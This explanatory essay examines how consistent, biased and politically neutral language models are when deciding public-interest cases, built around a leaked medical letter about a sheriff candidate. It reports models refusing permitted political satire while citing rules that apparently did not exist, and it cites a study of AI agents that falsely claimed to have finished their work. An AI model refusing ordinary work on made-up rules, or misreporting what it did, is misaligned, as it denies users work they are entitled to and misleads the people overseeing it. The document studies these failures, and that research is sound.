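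When the cases stated each person's race, seven of the eight models chose Black people more often than white people, and GPT-4o chose them about twice as often. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking treated the two groups almost equally. In trials with four groups, most models chose Black people most often, followed by Latino, white and Asian people. Most of the models therefore reversed the historical pattern.

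Long and colleagues then replaced the labels with names that Americans tend to associate with a particular group. The preference mostly disappeared, although GPT-4o and Mistral Large still showed a smaller one. The preference returned when a case had both a name and a label.

One possible explanation is that developers trained the models too strongly to avoid prejudice. An editor could also defend some preference for Black people as a deliberate correction, since other newspapers may be ignoring them. But that editor would apply it to someone whose name and photograph suggested that she was Black, even if the police report didn't mention her race. The models responded mainly to the word "Black". Names are less certain evidence of race than labels, which might explain why the preference was weaker when only a name suggested race, but probably not why it almost disappeared.

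The models also differed greatly in the ages of the missing people they chose. Children made up about 75% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices but only about 25% of o3-mini's, and GPT-4o almost never chose an elderly person. Women and girls made up around 60% of the choices across the models. Signs of foul play made little difference, although human editors tend to find them compelling. A newsroom that switched models could change which missing people get a reporter without intending to.

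Long and colleagues report in a later poster that most newer models still preferred Black people. When they told some models to treat people equally and others to promote social justice, the size of the preference changed. In the earlier work, different instructions had produced nearly identical choices.

Long and colleagues did not give the cases to human editors, so they could not measure agreement. They also studied only missing people, whose families usually want publicity. In a crime story, or in the story about the sheriff candidate, more coverage would hurt its subject, so the same preference for covering Black people would put them at a disadvantage. The preference may not carry over to such stories, because a model that has learned to be careful about race might become more protective when publicity is harmful.

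### Matching the experts for the wrong reasons

If a single word can change a model's choice, its agreement with experts might also depend more on particular words than on the merits of the case. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) make this argument about ratings of news outlets in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*. They gave the text of 2,286 news homepages to six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose analysts assess outlets against written criteria such as corrections policies and openness about ownership.

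Six language models from 2024 and early 2025 agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rated unreliable. They agreed less often on the reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected about a third of them. None of the models saw NewsGuard's criteria.

Loru and colleagues offer three main pieces of evidence that the models did not get there by assessing the outlets as an analyst would:

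- Given only the web address, Gemini still reached an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it had the homepage. GPT-4o mini reached 0.77, compared with 0.79.
- When they had to list keywords behind their ratings, the models tied unreliable outlets to politically charged terms such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Two of them treated "local news" as a sign of reliability.
- The errors followed a pattern, since the models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than others. Loru and colleagues attribute this to associations in the training data and not to a partisan preference.

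They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when a plausible answer replaces checking. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) extends the argument to human and machine thinking in general. In the case of the clinic letter, a model may have learned that words such as "sheriff", "leaked" and "addiction" tend to appear in stories that newspapers print, and so recommend naming the man without considering whether his treatment affects the job. Such a model would agree with editors on most cases but fail on the unusual ones, where careful judgment matters most.

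The best reply is that the evidence fits other explanations just as well. A media analyst who saw only a famous newspaper's web address would also rate it correctly, because she remembers its record, and reputation is a good reason to trust an outlet. The web address test shows that the models already have information about many outlets, but not how they use a homepage when they have one, and Gemini's ratings did improve with the homepage. The keywords are also weak evidence, since a model can list words that had little to do with its answer, and Loru and colleagues themselves describe them as indirect evidence.

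Loru and colleagues had 50 non-experts and a system built on Gemini assess Italian news sites by the same steps, then compared the results on 27 sites. The non-experts' ratings had no meaningful relationship to NewsGuard's. The non-experts paid more attention than the model did to tone and writing style, and less to who owned the site. Loru and colleagues say that people who put accuracy first were probably reasoning about the content, while the model was probably relying on learned associations, but the experiment did not observe how either reached a decision.

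In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff object more generally that people who dismiss models as "just" predicting the next word should specify which capacity the models lack and show that they lack it. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts the warning that fluent text can be mistaken for knowledge. But it rejects the stage-by-stage comparison of human and machine judgment, which treats word prediction as the counterpart of weighing values, because the comparison assumes that the two processes have a similar structure.

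These replies refute the claim that models can't judge, but they don't resolve the practical worry. A model can often agree with editors or review boards on familiar cases and still use shallow methods. Long and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of shallow methods than the keywords are, because the models' choices changed when the experiment changed how a case conveyed the person's race.

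A researcher could try the same thing with the clinic letter. One version would describe the drunk driving on duty in the flat language of a medical file, and another would describe only the treatment, in tabloid language. Editors who understood the case would publish the first and hesitate over the second, while a model that relied on the wording would do the opposite.

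## Whether a model gives the same judgment twice

A model that changes its answer when a prompt is reworded may also give different answers to identical prompts. For example, two voters might paste the same clinic letter about a sheriff candidate into the same chatbot with the same request, and only one might get a summary that names him. The candidate's privacy would then depend on chance, even if the model agrees with careful editors most of the time.

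Repeated runs are only one of several ways to test consistency. In each test below, the facts of the case stay the same.

| What changes | Test on the clinic letter | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Send the same text many times | How often two runs agree |
| Wording | Paraphrase the letter or the question | How far the share of "publish" answers moves |
| Order | Put the election before the treatment, or "withhold" before "publish" | Flip rate, the share of cases where the decision changes |
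| Language | Ask in Spanish | Flip rate |
| User pressure | Reply "Are you sure?" without adding a fact | Share of answers the model reverses |
| Model version | Ask again after an update | Share of cases with a new majority answer |
| Model | Ask another company's model | Agreement or kappa |

### Why two runs differ

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next word, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one word at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest word. If the only possible answers are "publish" and "withhold", and the score for "publish" is higher by d, then at temperature T:

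probability of "publish" = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

If the logit for "publish" is 1.39 higher than the logit for the other answer, the model says "publish" in 80% of runs at a temperature of 1, which is OpenAI's default. The share rises to 94% at 0.5 and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. A model that reasons before it answers samples each word of its reasoning, so a run that begins by discussing the voters may reach a different conclusion from one that begins by discussing the patient.

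Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round the results of long sums, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add the numbers. That order can vary with the server and how busy it is. If two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness, but the answer can still change with the wording, because a paraphrase changes the scores the model gives to "publish" and "withhold". Suppose the "publish" score is 0.2 higher than the "withhold" score with one wording and 0.2 lower with another. At a temperature of 1, the share of "publish" answers falls from 55% to 45%. At 0, the model always answers "publish" with the first wording and "withhold" with the second, so a test that used only one of them would show perfect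 consistency.

### What voting can fix

The formula for agreement between two editors also works for two runs of one model. If a model outputs "publish" in 80% of runs, two runs both output "publish" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both output "withhold" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The two runs therefore agree 68% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin flips.

A developer can improve this by running the model five times and taking the majority answer. The chance of at least three "publish" answers is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five:

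0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942

Two such votes agree 0.942² + 0.058² = 89% of the time. The gain depends on how close the case is:

| "Publish" in single runs | Two runs agree | Majority of five says "publish" | Two majorities agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 68% | 57% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% | 89% |
| 95% | 91% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps least in close cases, where chance most affects the person in the story. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models compared pairs of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. A model that gives the same answer 80% of the time would need only seven.

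Voting also can't correct a bias, because it makes the model's most common answer even more common. If the letter is the private citizen's and should be withheld, a model that answers "publish" in 80% of single runs will be wrong in 94% of majority votes over five runs.

Combining different models helps only if they tend toward different judgments. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Where the grading rules left a point open to interpretation, the examiners split two to one, and both readings were coherent. But 22 of the 26 models gave grades that matched or came close to the majority's reading. A vote among the models would have made a disputed point look settled, and the same could happen with the original clinic letter.

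### Five hundred split decisions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) provide the closest legal evidence in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They took 500 federal appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 model to summarise the facts and each side's best arguments, and to change the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. They then asked each of three models from 2024 every question 20 times, at a temperature of 0.

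| Model | Questions on which it gave both answers | Answers that matched the court's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

These figures understate the models' stability, because a question counted as unstable if even one of 20 runs gave a different answer. With a split of 19 to 1, two runs picked at random still match about 90% of the time, and many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions had roughly that split. The cases had also divided experienced judges, so ordinary disputes would probably produce fewer reversals.

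A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. On one question, whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, all three models sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. A public-interest test with no fixed weights also lets a model weigh the arguments differently each time, so good reasoning in one answer is no evidence that the next answer will be the same.

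The models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers, far more often than with the courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that similar training may lead the models to similar answers, or that the summaries may have favoured one side. In either case, the models would share a leaning that voting would not remove.

### Repeat runs on newer models

Newer models can be much steadier, at least on some tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports by AI agents that had not finished a review. It decided whether each report admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed to be complete. It gave the same verdict in all eight identical runs for 91.1% of the reports, and a single run's verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Most disagreements were over whether a report had left out the gap or falsely claimed to be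 complete.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern in Jev, a system that makes yes-or-no decisions and reports a probability with each. On one set of graded answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed over five passes, all on items that Jev gave an average probability between 40% and 60%. Luna, a language model, judged 82 items twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71 of them (87%).

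A model's average results can stay steady while its individual decisions change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a model that compares chatbot answers for a benchmark called Arena-Hard. The total score moved by about a point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. A company choosing between chatbots might need only the total, but the sheriff candidate needs a consistent decision about his one letter. A platform could remove the same number of posts each week and still treat that letter differently on Monday and Tuesday.

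This noise complicates every other test. If a model answers "publish" 80% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 32% of the time. If a paraphrase lowers the share of "publish" answers to 50%, one run of each wording will disagree 50% of the time, but only 18 points of that come from the paraphrase. *Behind Aggregate Scores* therefore recommends comparing every change with a repeat of the original prompt. Requiring the model to give only a label changed 28.2 percentage points more outcomes than a repeat did, while presenting the task as coding assistance added 3.8 points.

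### Nine ways to ask about a trampoline

Suppose a contractor insured for "landscaping" installs an in-ground trampoline and a child is hurt on it. Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, consulted a chatbot about the meaning of "landscaping" in a case like this. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether small changes to the question alter such answers. They put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models in nine wordings, such as "is John covered", "is John not covered" and "do you disagree that John is covered". They read the models' probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, so random draws could not affect the results.

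In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 disputes, the model gave both answers, depending on the wording. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party with an interest in the result could go "prompt shopping", trying different wordings until one produced the answer it wanted. A campaign worker could do the same with the clinic letter.

This result is weaker evidence of inconsistent judgment than it seems, because most of the models were small and some had no training in following instructions. Several wordings also contained one or two negatives, which are hard for people too, so the models probably misread some questions rather than changing their judgment. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the answers were unanimous in only 33% of the combinations.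 Consistent answers could also be worthless, as when three models gave the same answer to the plain yes-or-no question for all 138 disputes.

The order of information can change a model's judgment even when the wording stays the same. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested this with six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. In an earlier experiment, people in Poland, including judges and prosecutors, had rated the defendant more likely to be guilty when the incriminating passage came last. The order also shifted GPT-4o's ratings and, to a smaller extent, those of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Instructions to deliberate carefully or justify the answer did not reliably remove the effect. The people read the cases in Polish and the models read them in English, so the comparison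 between people and models is less exact than the comparison between the two orders.

A developer who made every chatbot answer follow the same order would only hide the problem. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models that choose the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts when they repeated the test, but it chose one position about 62.5% of the time when they showed every pair in both orders. A model without position bias would choose each position 50% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came very close to that. Most newer models had small biases, but GPT-5.4, from March 2026, still chose one position about 58% of the time.

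Evidence on user pressure is less direct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that models from 2026 changed some verdicts in response to a cue of authority. It also found that different models tend to flip on the same prompts. When one model's verdict flipped, another's flipped 30% of the time, compared with 10% on other prompts, so a second model is a weaker safeguard than it would be if the models flipped independently. A model should reconsider its answer if the user adds a relevant fact, such as that the candidate campaigned on a lifetime of sobriety, but should not change it because the user insists that the public has a right to know about the candidate.

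### Different models on one case

A post may be removed from one platform and left up on another because the platforms use different models. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences, which combined the same phrases with the names of 125 groups. They compared the systems' hatefulness scores, which ran from 0 to 1. For hateful sentences about "woke people", Mistral's moderation service gave an average score of 0.943 and OpenAI's gave 0.417.

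That gap overstates the disagreement, because the systems use different scales. Mistral's service flagged sentences above 0.629 and OpenAI's above about 0.40, so each would flag a sentence that received its average score. Different scales can't explain why Mistral's service averaged 0.957 and GPT-4o 0.000 for sentences that praised "alt-right members". Fasching and Lelkes infer that some systems treat the mention of a group as a sign of hate, while others judge what the sentence says about it. A system that treated any mention of a clinic as a privacy violation would make a similar mistake with the on-duty letter.

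Models can also agree on the facts but differ on values. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that Rizner ran with a colleague at Filevine, a legal software company. They asked five models whether someone should break a contract for a better offer if the other side would receive full compensation. GPT-5 advised breaking it every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. All of them had correctly worked out when breaking the contract would pay. GPT-5 always gave the same advice and Opus nearly always did, but the advice a client received would depend almost entirely on which of the two he asked. Telling the models to act as the client's attorney made Opus advise a breach more often and Gemini less often.

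### The model as a strict judge

Other experiments found models more consistent than people. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an invented war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy influenced the judges more than precedent did. Precedent had more influence on GPT-4o, as it had on law students in the earlier experiment.

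Posner later described a second experiment, in which human judges and models decided which state's or country's law should govern a dispute. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of his April 2026 lecture, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models made no mistakes. The models followed the law equally well whether it was a rule or a standard, while the judges followed it somewhat more often when it was a rule, though that difference could have been due to chance.

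These results are compatible with the 500 split decisions. Precedent pointed clearly one way in the war crimes case, and the choice-of-law problem had a correct answer. In the appeals cases, the law didn't settle the answer, so someone had to weigh the arguments. Models seem to be steady only when a text settles the matter, and a public-interest exception usually leaves it open.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, treat the model's strictness as a limitation because experienced judges are presumably better at judging than students. That argument is incomplete, since experience might also make judges more willing to indulge people they like. A defendant's likeability is not a legal reason to reverse a conviction, so the model was arguably right to ignore it.

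But sympathy plays a different role in privacy cases, because a public-interest test requires the decider to weigh harm, including the harm to the man in the letter. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to consider sympathy, it acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Dismissing the candidate's medical history that way would be a mistake. A model might do better with a European list that names harm as a factor, because following the law would then require it to weigh harm.

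In a larger study, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three models with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, over about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied far less than the people's. The models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law and ignored the law when instructed to do justice, while the people balanced the two. Two developers might therefore get opposite answers about the clinic letter if one wrote "apply the privacy policy" in a chatbot's instructions and the other wrote "do what is fair", and each chatbot might repeat its answer to millions of users.

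### Two kinds of consistency

People who ask for consistent judgments can mean two things. Formal consistency means giving the same answer to every case that a rule's wording covers. Contextual consistency means giving the same considerations the same weight, so the answer changes when a relevant fact changes and not otherwise. Under a ban on health information about named people, a formally consistent model would withhold all five versions of the clinic letter. A contextually consistent model would treat the two parties' candidates alike but name the man who drove drunk on duty.

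Formal consistency is useful when a rule is good enough, as with home addresses, but it matters much less when the judgment should depend on context. In those cases, a model may score high on repeated runs only because its answers don't depend on the facts.

Contextual consistency is harder to check, because somebody has to decide which facts are relevant. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a chatbot for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes there is one correct answer. Even Supreme Court justices disagree about what "public concern" means, and a model that always picked the same meaning would settle the question for its users without resolving the disagreement. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

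Random answers would be no better. A Virginia judge lost his position after tossing a coin to settle a custody dispute. Posner said in his lecture that in a close case he would want a human to flip the coin, "so we can argue about it". His point has some force, because a judge signs the decision and the loser can appeal, but a candidate named in one voter's summary and not in another's may never learn that there was a decision to challenge.

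### Testing the clinic letter

A developer could test both kinds of consistency with the five versions of the letter. The developer should run the model with the policy and temperature the product will use, and ask only whether the summary should name the man. They should also record the exact model version, because a label such as "latest" can point to a different model next month.

1. Run each version of the letter 50 times without changes. If the model names the man in 80% of the runs, the true rate is probably between 67% and 89%.
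2. Write ten paraphrases of each version, some in the flat language of a medical file and some in tabloid language, and run each 50 times. Two people should first confirm that no fact has changed. Fifty runs per wording will usually reveal a shift of 20 points but will probably miss one of 10.
3. Reverse the order of the facts, and separately the order of the two possible answers.
4. Repeat the test in Spanish, with a second translator checking the first.
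5. After each answer, ask the model to reconsider without giving it any new information.
6. Repeat everything after each update, and on at least two other companies' models.

The first five steps take 3,750 runs for each model, if every change in steps 3 to 5 also gets 50 runs per version. The developer should write down the expected results beforehand:

| Version | Expected result |
|---|---|
| On duty | Names him in nearly every run |
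| Private citizen | Almost never names him |
| Twenty years | Names him no more often than in the original |
| Other party | Same rate as the original |
| Original | No fixed rate, but the rate stays the same across wordings, orders and languages |

Any single letter may have quirks, so the developer should also build the same variants for other cases, such as a school principal's bankruptcy or a judge's divorce.

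If the model names the candidate in 60% of runs on the original letter, a majority vote would make the answer only slightly more stable and would hide how close the case was. The developer could instead have the model summarise the letter without his name and tell the user why. On a platform, the developer could send the post to a person who has to sign the decision.

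## What political neutrality requires and how models score

A model could give the same answer about the clinic letter in all 50 runs and still treat the two parties' candidates differently. To find out, somebody has to compare the parties directly, and the result depends on what they mean by neutral. People use the word in at least three ways:

- Same treatment: the model makes the same decision when only the person's party changes.
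- Equal exposure: the model exposes the same share of each party's politicians.
- Acceptance: people on both sides regard the model's decisions as fair.

A swap test measures whether a model treats both sides the same. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar condition, "uniform neutrality", as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L). This means that model M should respond to request x in about the same way whether the accompanying data is K or L. In the clinic letter example, x is the request for a summary, and K and L can be the two party labels.

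In the sheriff's race, the model treats both sides the same if it would make the same decision about an identical letter naming the opponent. Equal exposure makes little sense for a single race, because only one candidate has a leaked letter. Naming him exposes only one party's candidate, and the only ways to even this out are to withhold the letter or find something about his opponent. Whether both sides would accept the model's decision depends on what the letter says. If it showed that he drove drunk on duty, supporters of both candidates would probably accept a summary that named him. With the original letter, his supporters would see naming him as an intrusion, and his opponent's supporters might see withholding his name as a cover-up.

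### When one side has behaved worse

The three versions conflict most clearly when one party has had more misconduct than the other. Suppose each party has 100 sheriffs in a state. Leaked letters prove that twenty of party A's sheriffs and ten of party B's have driven drunk on duty. Letters about some of the others show only that they had treatment.

| Policy | Party A named | Party B named | Same treatment | Equal exposure |
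|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name everyone who drove drunk on duty | 20 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Name all of B's drunk drivers but only half of A's | 10 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Name all the drunk drivers, plus ten from B who only had treatment | 20 | 20 | No | Yes |
| Name nobody | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The policy of naming every drunk driver is clearly the best of the four, although it exposes twice as many sheriffs from party A as from the other party. The two policies that equalise exposure by party either protect people who endangered the public or expose people who got help. Naming nobody satisfies both conditions but is useless to voters.

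Party A's supporters may or may not accept the model's judgments. They may think a model that names 20 of their sheriffs and 10 of the other party's is biased, especially if they don't trust the letters. They might also prefer the policy that names nobody, in which case the model would gain acceptance by hiding misconduct.

Unequal exposure is still a reason to check whether the parties' conduct, the reporting or the model produced the gap. Each party might have 20 drunk drivers, with only 10 of party B's discovered because reporters investigated party A twice as hard. A model that treated every letter the same would then pass on the reporters' bias without adding any of its own.

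### Is importance a political value?

Some people doubt that a public-interest judgment can be neutral at all. Their argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who makes a public-interest judgment must decide how important a fact is to the public.
2. How important a fact is depends on political values.
3. People on different political sides hold different political values.
4. A judgment that depends on values one side rejects is not neutral.

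If all four are true, and the values in question are always ones that one side rejects, no public-interest judgment is neutral.

The first premise is nearly right. A model that follows a rule, such as allowing anything in a public court record, doesn't have to assess importance in each case. But somebody had to assess it when writing the rule, so the rule moves the judgment to the developer.

The word "political" in the second premise is ambiguous. A value can be political because it concerns how people should be governed, or because it belongs to one party. The belief that police officers should obey the laws they enforce is political only in the first sense. Whether it matters that a candidate employed an undocumented immigrant, or once had an abortion, depends much more on which side is judging. The third premise is limited in the same way, because the parties disagree about many things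 but not about drunk police officers. Pashler and Heriot found that people rated stories as more important when the stories helped their own side, but the researchers had chosen controversial issues.

The fourth premise is true if neutrality means acceptance by both sides, but false if it means treating both sides the same, because a model can apply a disputed value equally to both parties. For example, a model might use the standard that a politician's affair matters only if he has campaigned on family values. Many people would reject that standard, but the model could still apply it to every politician, regardless of party.

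So the argument shows that some public-interest standards can't be neutral between values, but not that every decision under them is partisan. Fisher and colleagues argue more broadly that neutrality is impossible, and they give several further reasons. A moderate position is still a position, and taking no action favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can confirm that a decision was neutral, because an observer can't be sure of its consequences or the decider's intentions. Training data carries human biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular answer.

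The point about inaction applies to the letter, because withholding it helps the candidate and releasing it helps his opponent. But a decision can help one side without favouring it. A referee who awards a penalty helps one team, and the other team has a complaint only if he would have ignored the same foul committed against it.

### Approximating neutrality by procedure

Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and suggest eight ways for developers to approximate it. For public-interest judgments, the most promising approximation is a symmetric procedure. People from both parties agree on the criteria before they know whom the criteria will affect, where possible the model decides without seeing the party, and a swap test checks the results.

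This reply mostly works, but applying criteria the same way to both parties can't correct criteria that affect one party more. If party A's candidates campaign on family values far more often, the standard about affairs will expose more of that party's candidates, and a swap test that changes only the party label won't reveal the imbalance. A standard that counted only hypocrisy about taxing the rich could do the same to party B's candidates. The best protection is to have both sides help choose the criteria, although they may agree on very few, or agree on ones that protect politicians from voters.

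Several of the other approximations work for political questions but not for deciding whether to expose someone. On a question about taxes, a model can present every reasonable view and let the user choose, but it can't both name the sheriff candidate and leave him anonymous. If it names him, labelling the answer as possibly biased doesn't restore his privacy. Fisher and colleagues also suggest relying on models with different leanings, but if four chatbots withhold his name and a fifth gives it, everyone can find out who he is.

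Refusing to answer is the simplest way to approximate political neutrality, and it can be even-handed if the model refuses for both sides. Fisher and colleagues point out that refusing for only one side makes the whole system biased. This can happen even if each refusal looks reasonable on its own.

### A swap test with 200 pairs

Suppose a developer invents 200 cases like the clinic letter, each in two versions that differ only in the politician's party. For each version, the model decides whether to name him. It makes the same decision on both versions in 176 cases and different decisions in the other 24.

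| | Names party B's figure | Withholds party B's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Names party A's figure | 90 | 18 |
| Withholds party A's figure | 6 | 86 |

The 176 matching pairs show how often party makes no difference. Only the 24 split pairs can show which way the model leans. If it had no lean, each split pair would be equally likely to go against either party, like a coin toss. The chance of 18 or more heads in 24 tosses is

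(134,596 + 42,504 + 10,626 + 2,024 + 276 + 24 + 1) / 2²⁴ = 190,051 / 16,777,216 = 0.0113

where the numbers in the bracket count the ways to get 18, 19 and so on up to 24 heads. A lean against party B would have been just as interesting, so the developer doubles the figure to get a two-sided p of about 0.02. Statisticians know this calculation as the exact McNemar test. A model with no lean would produce a split at least this uneven in about one test out of 44.

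The model names 108 of party A's 200 figures (54%) and 96 of party B's (48%). The size of the lean is this gap of 6 percentage points, not the p-value. With 200 pairs, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 11 points. The 6-point gap is far smaller than the 32 points by which the most ideological Supreme Court justices favoured speakers from their own side. But if a chatbot received 100,000 such requests about each party, it would expose 6,000 more people from party A.

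Random variation between runs makes a lean harder to detect. If the model were less steady, it might split 60 pairs, 36 against party A and 24 against party B. The gap would still be 6 points, but p would rise to about 0.155. A developer can reduce this noise by running every version many times and comparing the shares. A small test can also miss a lean. If the model split six of 50 pairs, five against one party and one against the other, p would be about 0.22, so a developer could make a model appear neutral by testing too few cases.

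An even split can hide a problem too. Of 24 split pairs, 12 might expose party A's figures over affairs and 12 might expose party B's over money. The totals would balance, but a politician's protection on either subject would still depend on his party. The developer should report the results by subject. It should also choose the subjects in advance, because testing 44 will probably turn up one false alarm at this level.

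### Why real politicians make poor pairs

Real cases make it hard to test whether a model treats a Republican politician's drunk-driving arrest like a Democrat's. Two real arrests also differ in the year, the office, whether anybody was hurt, whether a court convicted the driver, and whether he lied about it. Any of these differences could justify a different decision. For the same reason, it is hard to learn much about partisanship from how newsrooms treated hacked campaign files.

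Politicians also differ in fame. A model's training data contains far more about a president than about a county sheriff, and may already include the story. A researcher also can't change only a famous politician's party, because his real party is in the training data and a letter that contradicts it looks like a mistake. Putting his name on somebody else's medical record would also create a false and damaging document about a real person.

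Invented politicians avoid these problems, although a bare party label may draw more attention than it would in a real letter. Long and colleagues found that models reacted to a stated race but hardly reacted to names that suggested one. A careful test would therefore convey party in several ways, such as a label, an endorsement or a campaign slogan. Researchers could still use real cases as a rough check if editors from both parties first agreed on which were comparable.

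### Ten models and ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on unequal treatment of real leaders. In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from six developers on questions about ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

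The Board asked each model to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets in each place: an office such as the presidency, a named leader, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. It included offices as well as names because some leaders are much better known than others. It sent each request five times, in English, from Australia. These requests, together with others for opinions and violent material, produced 13,524 responses.

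On average, the models refused 14% of the requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. The averages conceal large differences:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
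| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 refused fairly often, but at almost the same rate whether or not the target was in a restrictive place, while Llama 4 Maverick refused only when it was. Three models had little or no gap between the two groups, so developers can avoid one. Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, so local law can't fully explain the refusals.

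Some refusals cited rules that, as far as the Board could tell, did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all five requests for a flyer about China's president, Xi Jinping, and some of its refusals cited a policy against such material about any political leader. But it produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited a similar policy when refusing flyers about Xi and the Saudi crown prince, but it never refused one about Trump. A user who saw only one of these refusals would have no reason to doubt the rule.

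Part of the gap may be defensible. The flyer request mentioned a protest in the country concerned, and a person who carries a flyer against the king through Bangkok can go to prison. That risk is relevant, although a model could also have written the flyer and warned the user. It is a much weaker excuse for refusing the limerick, because that request mentioned no protest. Most models did refuse flyers more often than limericks.

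The models refused 41% of requests for opinions, whether the place was restrictive or permissive. When they did answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places. But 57% of those answers mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% for the permissive places, so many of them expressed concern for the protester rather than approval of the government.

The Oversight Board is cautious in its conclusions because it used few prompts, models change often, and it could not tell whether training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions caused the differences. It tested the underlying models, not the chatbots that people use, and did not vary the user's language or location. The size of the gap is also uncertain because the test covered only ten places. Using a statistical model, the Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high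 for the restrictive places, with a range of about 2.8 to 27.

### How developers test for political bias

Developers mostly test whether their models discuss politics fairly. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), six models answered 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair took opposing sides, for example by asking for an essay in favour of the Democratic or the Republican approach to healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether both answers were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.

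| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic treats the differences among the top four models as negligible. The models also ran with different settings, and only some had the standing instructions their developers use in chatbots. Those instructions can change the scores considerably.

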